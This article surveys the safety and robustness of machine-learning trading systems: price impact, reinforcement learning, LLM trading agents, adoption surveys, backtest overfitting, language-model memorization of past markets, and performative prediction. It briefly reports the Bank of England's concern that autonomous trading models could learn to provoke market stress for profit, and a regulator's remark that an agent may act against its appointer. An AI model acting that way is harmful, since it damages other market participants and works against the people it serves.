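# Safety and robustness of machine learning systems in financial markets

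## How learning systems trade and what safety means in a market

Machine learning systems in financial markets are programs that learn from data how to forecast prices, carry out orders, quote prices to other traders or, since large language models arrived, run a whole trading account. The Bank of England noted in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that some of the statistical techniques behind them are at least a decade old. Researchers who work on the safety and robustness of these systems study how they fail. A forecasting model may lose its owner's money, and a program built to seek profit may break the law. Several hundred programs, each behaving sensibly, may also sell at the same moment and push the price down.

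### Orders, quotes and price impact

Most stock exchanges run an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $9.99, and the offers to sell are 400 shares at $10.01, 600 at $10.02 and a larger batch at $10.03. The midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is $10.00. A trader who wants 1,000 shares at once buys all of the two cheapest batches and pays an average of $10.016 per share. The lowest remaining offer to sell is $10.03, so the order has raised the midpoint by one cent, to $10.01.

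Many of the offers in the order book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 makes two cents a share. Market makers can lose money if the price drops while they hold shares, or if the other trader knows something they don't. When these risks grow, they offer to trade fewer shares, with a larger gap between their buying and selling prices, or stop making offers. Liquidity (how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much) therefore depends on offers that traders can withdraw in an instant.

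Economists compress all this into one line:

Δp = λ × q

Here Δp is the change in price and q is net order flow, the number of shares traders buy minus the number they sell by taking offers already in the book. λ (lambda) is the price impact per share. In the example, 1,000 shares moved the price by one cent, so λ is 0.00001 dollars per share. If traders then buy 30,000 shares this way and sell 10,000, net order flow is 20,000 and the formula predicts a rise of 20 cents. The straight line is a simplification, since the impact of very large orders tends to flatten out and part of it fades. λ also varies. In a thin market where it is five times as high, the same flow moves the price by a dollar.

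### Forecasters, reinforcement learners and language-model agents

A supervised forecaster learns from a table of past cases. Each case pairs what traders knew at some moment (recent returns, volumes, the state of the order book, company accounts, the tone of the news) with what the price did next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The model outputs a number, such as the expected return over the next ten minutes, and a separate rule turns that number into an order. According to the Bank of England, firms that trade by algorithm in very liquid markets already improve these forecasts with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. Training does not take profit into account, so a model with a very small error can still lose money after trading costs.

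Reinforcement learning puts the trading itself inside the training. The system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One common job is execution: sell 100,000 shares before the close. The inputs are the shares left, the time left and the state of the book, the action is how many to sell now, and the reward is the cash received less some penalty for risk. Another job is market making, where the action is a pair of quotes and the reward is the income from the difference between them, less a penalty for holding too much stock. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the general objective. The system looks for the policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of

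R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T

where R with a subscript is the reward at that step, T is the last step and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In trading, they note, designers typically divide each return by its volatility, so that the system holds smaller positions when prices swing more. A legal rule or a cost to other traders has no weight in this sum unless someone writes it in.

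Q-learning is a simple way of finding a good policy. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s: its current estimate of all the discounted reward that will follow. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace with". Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. For example, suppose a quoting program with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 has an entry of 5 for "no stock in hand, quote narrowly". It quotes narrowly, earns 2 and lands in a state whose best entry is 6. The new estimate of the action's value is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 5 to 5.24.

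A program that always took the action with the highest estimated value would learn nothing about the others. Designers therefore make it explore by acting at random some of the time, frequently early in training and less often later. Random moves are harmless in a board game, but a random order in a live market can lose money and move the price, so developers do most of the exploring in a simulator. The simulator's accuracy in modeling how other traders respond therefore limits how well the finished policy can perform.

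An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to read market data and news and decide on trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a common academic pattern in which the model fills several roles (analyst, researcher, manager, trader) that jointly process the data and decide whether to buy, hold or sell. Some designs add a memory. FinMem, a system surveyed by Aldridge and colleagues, stores daily news in a shallow layer, quarterly reports in an intermediate layer and annual reports in a deep layer, and retrieves from all three before each decision.

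It is harder to tell what an LLM agent optimises than what a Q-learner does, because a Q-learner has a reward that an outsider can write down and inspect. The LLM's developer trained it to predict text and follow instructions. In most designs the trading goal is given in a few sentences of the prompt, often with no explicit reward.

### Why markets are hard to learn from

Trading signals are weak. Suppose a forecast has a true average return of 0.02% a day, about 5% a year, in an asset whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Over n days, the average return has a standard error of 1% divided by the square root of n, so it takes 10,000 trading days, or about forty years, for the true edge to be two standard errors above zero. Nobody has forty comparable years of data, and a developer who picks the best of many candidate strategies on a shorter record will often choose one that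 was just lucky.

Other traders also respond. If a pattern makes money, people find it and trade on it until the profit is gone, and anyone who notices that a program always buys after a certain signal can buy first and sell to it. The standard proof that a Q-learning table settles on the right values assumes that an action in a given state always has the same odds of each outcome. That assumption fails when the outcome depends on rivals who are learning too.

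A model's own trades also move the price. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the share from the order book above, with λ at 0.00001, will rise by 10 cents, and its owner buys 20,000 shares in small pieces. The purchases alone push the price up by 20 cents, so the owner pays on average about 10 cents a share above the starting price, and the whole predicted gain goes to the sellers. No test on past prices would have revealed this, because those prices were set before the owner's purchases. If the owner later retrains the model on data that includes this period, it will learn from price moves that it helped to cause.

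### Safety for the firm and safety for the market

For the firm that runs it, a trading system is safe if it keeps losses to what the firm can bear and stays within the law. Newer agents make this partly a problem of delegation. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a speech published on 11 November 2026 that an agent acting against the interests of whoever appointed it is an old danger. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability but did not ask for new regulations.

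Safety for the market concerns conditions across all firms: whether prices stay somewhere near fundamental value (what an asset is worth given the income it will pay), whether liquidity lasts through a bad day, and whether there is contagion, the spread of one firm's trouble to others. The Bank of England makes the same distinction between weaknesses in individual institutions and weaknesses in the system. It warns that firms may each manage their risks well and still destabilise the market together, because they lack the information or the incentive to take the collective outcome into account.

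If twenty funds each own 5,000 of the 10-dollar shares, each might run a program that sells its whole position when the price falls by 3%. This is a sensible precaution for a single fund. With λ at 0.00001, one fund's sale moves the price by 5 cents, or half a percent. But if bad news takes the price down 3%, all twenty programs sell. Net order flow is minus 100,000 shares, and the price drops by a further dollar, a tenth of its starting value, even though every program worked as designed and no fund broke a limit or a law. The one-dollar estimate is optimistic because it assumes that λ stays constant while market makers absorb 100,000 shares in a falling market. Automated selling contributed to the flash crash of May 2010, a steep fall in US share prices that largely reversed within the hour.

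A program can also ruin its small owner without affecting the wider market, which is common but matters less. Cases where the firm gains from harm to the market are more troubling. The Bank of England raises the possibility that autonomous models could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, though it does not claim to have observed this.

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members questioned in February whether AI-driven scenarios add anything to the known risks of algorithmic trading. The Consortium is a forum of practitioners that the Bank convenes with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Members also noted that AI differs in scale and in being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The doubt is fair, because the twenty funds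 above need no machine learning, only a one-line rule. Machine learning changes how firms come to have the same rule and whether anyone knows that they do. The Bank of England grants that it could also help, because better risk management would leave fewer funds forced to sell when prices fall, and portfolios more closely tailored to each client might make holdings less alike.

### Who uses what, and who lets it trade

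The newest figures for institutions come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Firms had until 31 July to respond, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), and the two bodies published the results on 26 October. Replies came from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 196 firms, 86% used AI in some form, up from 58% in 2022 and 75% in 2024, when the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on 118 firms. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between rounds, so these figures are only a rough guide to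 how much AI use has grown.

On agents, DIGIT reports these answers from the 105 firms:

| What firms reported | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|
| Any AI agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, in use or planned within a year | at most 9% for any of these |

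Two percent of 105 firms is about two. The percentages also give a small insurer and a global bank equal weight, although the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). None of these numbers measures share of trading volume.

The survey's questions about agents leave out much of the older automation, so the results don't show that people still make nearly all the trades. In that older automation, a decision tree refines a forecast and a conventional algorithm sends the orders. In April 2025 the Bank of England described that arrangement as already widespread among algorithmic traders, but said autonomous AI-based trading models did not yet appear to be.

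*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) gives a larger but looser international figure, with 52% of financial-sector respondents actively adopting agents. This includes 29% who were running pilots and 23% who had gone further. Reuters (2026) reported the figure alongside a June 2026 warning about autonomous AI in finance from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The survey's 628 respondents included 203 fintech companies and 149 traditional institutions, and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. The work was mostly unrelated to trading. Four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions such as process automation and software engineering, and the leading customer-facing use was customer support.

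The large trading houses JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). "AI" here presumably means the newer agents, since conventional execution algorithms send orders without a person approving each one.

Academic work on LLM agents is well ahead of this, at least on paper. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs, seven of which had released code, and found no component for executing orders in any of those seven. These programs produce decisions, and a developer who wants them to trade has to build the link to a broker.

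Retail brokers have started to supply that link. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, had reported by September 2026. The count is the company's own and doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how often they trade. Still, it is far more direct evidence of authority to trade than anything in the institutional surveys. British consumers have been more cautious so far. Research by the FCA found that 16% used AI for personal finance, mostly to summarise, explain and compare. In research that the FCA commissioned for a review of retail finance, a fifth of people said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set.

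## Why strategies that pass tests on past data fail in live trading

A backtest runs a trading strategy over past data and adds up what it would have earned. Developers depend on backtests because the alternative, trading real money until the results are clear, can take years. A strategy that passes may later fail because the market changed, but many would fail even in an unchanged market because the backtest overstated what they could earn.

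The usual measure of a strategy's performance is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns, normally stated per year. Holding the US stock market has had a long-run ratio of about 0.4, so a strategy with a ratio of 1 or more attracts attention.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies on five years of data and none has any merit, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios will still differ from zero because five years is a short sample. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio near zero is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.45 for five years. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best strategy's measured Sharpe ratio will average 3.24 standard errors above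 zero, or about 1.45. The chance that none of the strategies reaches 1 is about three in a million. When the firm trades the best one with real money, its expected Sharpe ratio is zero, minus the effect of trading costs.

A standard approximation gives the expected maximum for any number of trials N:

E[max] ≈ 0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and e is 2.718. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of trials, but a few dozen are enough to make it large. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues repeat a rule that five years of daily data can support no more than 45 variations of a strategy. This limit follows from the formula, because with N at 45 the expected maximum is 2.24, and multiplying that by 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1 from luck alone.

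Forty-five trials is very few by the standards of machine learning, where every network size, set of input variables, random seed and rewording of a language model's prompt counts as another trial. Setting aside the final year of data for testing helps only once, because a developer who adjusts the strategy after seeing the result and then tests it again has started selecting on that year too.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It compares the measured ratio with the one that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to show:

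DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data) and n is the number of returns. SR₀ is the expected maximum from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The skewness g₃ and the kurtosis g₄ (3 for a normal distribution) allow for strategies that make small steady gains and now and then lose heavily. Z turns the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1. For five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and trials that differ only by luck, it comes out like this:

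| Measured annual Sharpe ratio | 1 strategy tried | 45 tried | 1,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The same track record is nearly conclusive if it was the only attempt, but no more informative than a coin toss if it was the best of a thousand. The number of independent trials, N, has to be estimated because variations on one idea are correlated, and a thousand of them may amount to only a few dozen independent trials. More often, nobody outside the firm can make that estimate because, as Bailey and colleagues complain, authors typically don't report how many versions they tried.

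A cruder remedy is to set a higher threshold for every strategy. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu reviewed hundreds of published predictors of stock returns and argued in 2016 that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3, rather than the usual 2. (The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, which for a strategy is about the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years.) Harvey and Liu had already worked out in 2013 how large a "haircut" to apply to a reported Sharpe ratio for a given number of tests. The winner in the example has a t-statistic of 3.24, so it would pass even the stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false winner among 1,000 strategies at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 3.9, which is equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of 1.74 over five years.

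Chen and Zimmermann (2018) dispute that the published record is so bad. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, they estimated the bias for 156 portfolios built on published predictors and found that corrected returns were only 12% smaller than the original ones. Returns varied too much across predictors to be explained by luck, and they put the right t-statistic hurdle at just 1.8. This is good evidence about predictors that survived journal review, but we can infer little from it about rules that a program generates by the thousands overnight, with no referee asking why any of them should work.

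### Future information, missing companies and ignored costs

A backtest can be wrong even when the developer tried only one strategy, because small shortcuts can let in information from the future. Statistical agencies revise GDP figures for years, so a test that feeds the model today's figure for the first quarter of 2012 gives it a number nobody had at the time. Rescaling each input by its average over the whole period also uses future information, and so does computing a signal from the closing price and assuming that the order went through at that price.

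Survivorship bias is a leak of this kind. A test on the companies in the S&P 500 today leaves out those that went bankrupt or shrank, and includes young companies years before anyone could know they would grow into the index. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies of mutual funds that put the distortion at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The distortion is probably much larger in a test on a few famous stocks, because those stocks became famous by rising in price.

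Trading costs are another reason strategies fail. A trader who buys and later sells the 10-dollar share from the earlier example pays the market maker two cents, or 0.2% of the price. A trader using the forecast with a true edge of 0.02% a day therefore has to hold the position for ten days to cover this cost. Trading in and out every day loses 0.18% a day, or more than a third of the trader's capital in a year, while a backtest at the midpoint price shows a gain of about 5%. Commission and the price impact of larger orders add to the loss.

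Published tests of LLM trading agents have tended to make several of these mistakes at once. Li and colleagues list the periods and stocks behind nine systems. TradingAgents, a design in which several language-model roles confer, had three months and three stocks. FinMem, the system with layered memory, had six months and five. They then built a testing framework, FINSABER, and first re-ran FinMem on four of its stocks over nearly the same months, from October 2022 to April 2023, charging a retail broker's commission. The Sharpe ratios came out as follows:

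| | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as originally reported | 2.68 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| FinMem re-run with GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 1.70 | 0.30 | −0.55 |
| FinMem re-run with GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.97 | 0.79 |
| Buying the share and holding it | −0.34 | 1.33 | −0.46 | 0.97 |

The first result may still be correct despite the gap. FinMem is older than GPT-4o, so the underlying model differed, and Li and colleagues had to choose a cost and a risk-free rate because earlier papers left them out. But the table does show how unreliable a six-month figure is. Replacing one OpenAI model with a smaller version turns a loss on Microsoft into a gain, or the reverse.

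The main test covers 2004 to 2024. In each window, every strategy trades stocks chosen by a fixed rule from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later disappeared. With five stocks picked at random (91 companies over the whole period), buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, and ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method from the 1970s, had 0.26. The LLM systems FinAgent and FinMem had 0.09 and −0.25. With low-volatility stocks, buying and holding had 0.70 and FinAgent had 0.24.

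FinAgent's one good result was on stocks that had recently risen, where it earned 14% a year, more than any other strategy, and beat the return predicted by its market exposure by 6.6 percentage points. But its returns were so erratic that a strategy with no skill would do as well about a third of the time (p = 0.35). Relative to its trading, FinMem paid five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent. Li and colleagues did not tune the simple competing rules, which if anything made the agents look better by comparison. However, they tested only two agents, and the models behind them date from 2024.

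### Models that remember the past they are tested on

Testing a language model on past data can leak future information in a way that careful handling of the input data cannot prevent. A developer can test a conventional forecaster on 2015 by training it only on data up to 2014. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text up to October 2023, so if the developer gives it news from March 2020 and asks whether to buy, it may already have learned what happened next.

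*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) states the difficulty formally. The tester wants the answer that a model trained only on information up to date t would give, but gets the answer of a model trained on later information as well. The input is the same in both cases and is legitimate, but the model applied to it contains information from after date t. For example, a model that knows about the 2008 crisis may rate a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative, while a model trained in 2007 would have called it optimistic.

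Researchers tested how much GPT-4o had memorized by asking it for economic figures, given only the name of the series and the date. They also showed it about nine front-page headlines at a time, all from one day's *Wall Street Journal* with the date removed, and asked when they had appeared.

| What GPT-4o had to recall | Before its training cutoff | After |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
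| S&P 500, right direction of daily change | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of a day's headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

Recall was patchier for individual companies and depended on the prompt. When asked for Apple's month-end price with no other information, GPT-4o was off by 36% on average. The error fell to 6% when the prompt included the two previous month-end prices, but this is weak evidence of recall because repeating last month's price would also land fairly close. The direction of the monthly change is better evidence, and GPT-4o got it right 73% of the time without the earlier prices and 84% with them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a recall test sets only a lower limit on what a model has memorized, since a different prompt may bring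 out more.

The obvious remedies worked badly. GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, though there were at most six of those. When names, numbers, places and dates were removed from the opening remarks of company earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also placed a call from the furniture maker Ethan Allen in the right quarter of 2018, based on remarks about production delays and a change in the tax laws.

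*Profit Mirage* (2025) extended the audit to other developers' models, testing GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The models scored highest on questions about how a share had reacted to a specific corporate event. Such strong recall is a problem because most LLM trading agents are built to react to company news.

A model's memory of past outcomes apparently does not always inflate its test results. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin, credited in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) with the first systematic study of the problem in finance, found that GPT forecast returns better from headlines with the company names removed, even within its training period. The model's general associations with a company seemed to interfere with its forecasts more than remembered outcomes helped them.

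This affects how to read FINSABER, because almost all of its test period lies inside GPT-4o's training data. Li and colleagues argue that any leak would have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more damning. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that neither good nor bad forecasts from within the training period can be interpreted, because the model might be imitating what people believed at the time. They are right in principle, but the first argument still carries weight in practice. If an agent does worse than buying and holding when it may have memorised the answers, there is no reason to expect it to do better when it can't have. Its results still can't be used to measure how good the model's own judgement is.

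More recent work tries to measure the leak or avoid it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test that needs no retraining. The researcher first asks the model whether it recalls which way an outcome went and records the probability it assigns to its answer. The researcher then regresses actual outcomes on the model's forecast, with an added term for the forecast multiplied by that recall probability. A positive coefficient on the added term means that forecasts work better where recall is stronger, so the model is relying partly on memory. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, and a clean result can't rule out memories that the recall question missed. Filters that try to discard contaminated signals, the subject of *MemGuard-Alpha*, have the same limitation.

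*MemTrial* (2026) compares how well language models divide money among asset classes before and after their training cutoffs, with an equal split as the benchmark. With dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month on a measure of investor benefit before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 afterward. With dates shown, it was 0.08 ahead before the cutoff and 0.08 behind afterward, so hiding the dates did not reduce its earlier advantage. Five of the six models with a published cutoff trailed the equal split after it. The gaps are small, and the months after a cutoff may have been harder for investing. But in a separate test, every model could recall asset-class returns from a date alone for months before its cutoff and hardly any for later months, which makes memory the likelier explanation.

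*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids the problem by collecting each model's estimate of an economic indicator before the statistical agency publishes the figure, so no model can have memorised it.

### Contests with real money

Live trading has the same advantage, and its fees and prices are real. The best-known example is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, which Wang and Saxena list among the companies already providing trading agents to retail users. In its first season, in October and November 2025, Nof1 gave six models the same instructions and market data, and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished up about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost roughly 30% to 60%.

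These results don't show which model trades better, because they cover only seventeen days. That is about a twentieth of a year, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.6. If none of the six models had any skill, the best would still be expected to show a ratio of nearly 6, which no fund sustains. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the models used borrowed money to bet on a few coins that mostly move together, and a couple of bets could settle the order. The heavy losses do show that these models, with this prompt, took risks that could ruin a small account within weeks. A $10,000 account is too small to measure price impact, which begins to matter with much larger sums.

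### What a sound test needs

The main evidence should come from data after the model's training cutoff, with the prompt, model version and trading rules fixed beforehand. Researchers often instead rely on a long test inside the training period and add a few later months as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why such a short check is inadequate. With seventeen monthly forecasts, the standard error of a coin-flipper's success rate is 12 percentage points, so the check would detect only a very large drop in accuracy.

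Clean data arrive slowly. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, needs four years before its measured ratio is two standard errors above zero, and by then the model's developer will have retired it. Testing on many unrelated assets at once shortens the wait. Some researchers instead train language models on text in chronological order and save a version at each date, so that a test on 2015 can use a model trained on no later text. That allows long backtests without the leak, although the results may not apply to the much larger commercial models that people trade with.

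Developers should report how many strategies, prompts and models they tried, including the ones they abandoned, because without that number a reader can't tell which column of the deflated Sharpe table applies. Costs should include commission, the gap between buying and selling prices, price impact at the size the owner intends to trade and, for LLM agents, the fee for each query to the model.

LLM agents are also non-deterministic, so a single run may be lucky. Repeating a test over the same month shows how much the result depends on the model's randomness, but not how much it depends on the market, because the prices are the same in every run.

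## What happens when the market changes after training

Even a flawless backtest shows only how a model performs in the market that produced the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. How much harm the shift does and whether anyone can notice it in time depend on what has changed.

### New inputs and new relations

The training data reflect how often each model input x occurs, P(x), and which returns y tend to follow it, P(y | x). Either can change without the other.

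When volatility jumps, a model that learned from days when a share moved by 1% may have to extrapolate to days when it moves by 8%, even if the true relation between inputs and returns has not changed. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), a study of automated market making, shows that such shifts can differ between shares. Between the validation and test periods of its 2020 data, Apple's shares traded far more often, with larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The number of trades in Tesla hardly changed, but its price gaps, returns and volatility did. As long as the relation between inputs and returns holds, a developer can partly correct for the shift by giving extra weight to old cases that resemble the new conditions.

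A new monetary regime can change the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For most of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so a model could learn to hold bonds as protection. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and shares and bonds fell together. The drop in share prices looked like earlier drops in the model's inputs, but bonds did the opposite of what the model had learned. Reweighting the inputs cannot fix this, as *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out, because the old cases mostly show bonds rising when shares fall.

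The change may also come from the model and its imitators, whose own orders move the prices that later versions learn from.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this feedback a mathematical form and named stock prices among their examples. A model with parameters θ leads people to act, and their actions produce data with a distribution D(θ). Retraining then follows the rule

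θ_new = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_old)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes gives back the same model.

Suppose good news will raise the 10-dollar share from the earlier examples by 4 cents, and traders who follow the model buy 500 shares for every cent it predicts. With λ at 0.00001, each predicted cent adds half a cent to the price. The first model predicts a rise of 4 cents, and the price rises by 6. The retrained model predicts 6, and the price rises by 7. With further retraining, the forecasts go to 7, 7.5 and 7.75 and settle at 8, where they match the actual rise. The traders can still earn only 4 of those 8 cents, because selling their shares lowers the price by the 4 cents that their buying added.

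If they bought 1,000 shares or more per predicted cent, the forecasts would grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss function can change, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. For a single forecast with squared error, γ/β equals 1, so the condition holds when a predicted cent moves the price by less than a cent.

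Feedback can also weaken a pattern. Suppose the imitators buy just before the period in which the model predicts a gain. Their buying raises the starting price and leaves less to earn. If they buy 500 shares for each cent of predicted gain, successive models forecast gains of 4, 2, 3 and 2.5 cents, and the forecasts settle near 2.7. At 1,000 shares, the forecasts alternate between 4 and 0 indefinitely, because the buying removes the pattern, the next model predicts no gain, and the pattern returns when the imitators stop buying.

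Slower retraining can end this cycle. If each new model moves only halfway toward the value that best fits the latest data, the forecast goes from 4 to 2 and stays there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a form of regularisation that slows retraining to do this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that continually updating learners also end up stable if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

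A stable model may still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest loss on the data it causes. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of who else is trading or what the central bank does.

### Predictors that fade after publication

The best market evidence of such feedback comes from academic finance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest, and followed the portfolio through three periods, with data up to 2013.

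| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Any return that came from luck in the original sample would vanish as soon as the sample ended, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck can explain. They attribute at least the other 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns held up better where trading is expensive, and trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication.

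The timing of the decline suggests that luck matters even less. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns are about 25% lower three years after the original sample, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. It attributes 38 percentage points of the 50% decline to a real fall in expected returns.

Publication's role in the decline is less certain. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compares published predictors with rules picked mechanically from 29,000 accounting-based strategies, using only their results in the same original samples. The two groups did about equally well afterward, and the published predictors lost roughly half of their returns. If unpublished rules do no better, traders may be finding the patterns without academic help, or cheaper and faster trading may be reducing the returns on all of them.

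*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 published predictors of stock returns. The median portfolio based on these predictors earned 0.48% a month through 2005 and 0.19% afterward. Excluding the smallest companies, which large funds can barely trade, lowers the later figure to 0.07% before trading costs. Two-thirds of the predictors still had positive returns, but the spread of results was almost exactly what chance would produce if none of them worked.

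Developers use many of these predictors as inputs to machine-learning models. Chen and Welch exclude machine-learning combinations from their conclusion, but they cite work by Chen and Velikov in which combinations of many predictors earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month before costs through 2005, and between 0% and 0.2% after costs since then.

### Learning systems on either side of a break

Firms rarely publish their failures, so the evidence on machine learning systems comes mostly from backtests that cover periods before and after a market change. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) evaluates a decision-tree model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return. It measures the model's skill by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where zero means no skill.

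| Forecast horizon | 2016 to 2023 | 2024 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trading days | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 60 trading days | 0.160 | −0.005 |
| 90 trading days | 0.192 | −0.021 |

Sanderink attributes the drop to a rally in AI shares that changed which companies led the market. Some of the drop may instead reflect selection on past data, since 2024 was the first year held back from development. Someone who watched only profits would have thought the model was improving. A simulated portfolio based on the 20-day ranking had an average annual return of 80% up to 2023 and 137% afterward, helped by one month in which it gained 64%.

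The crash of March 2020 led to losses in one study and inflated a strategy's results in another. *VertiFuseX* (2026) tested forecasting models on the crash and on the falling market of 2022, with automatic stop-losses and a three-day pause after each one. Even the best result was a loss of about 10% in both periods. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested a strategy that bets that an unusual gap between the share prices of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola will close. Its Sharpe ratio over 2018 to 2023 was 0.67, but without February to April 2020 the ratio falls to 0.28 and the profit from $16,941 to $5,759. Eight or nine trades are too few for either ratio to be reliable, but a developer could easily have mistaken the gains from one crisis for a lasting edge.

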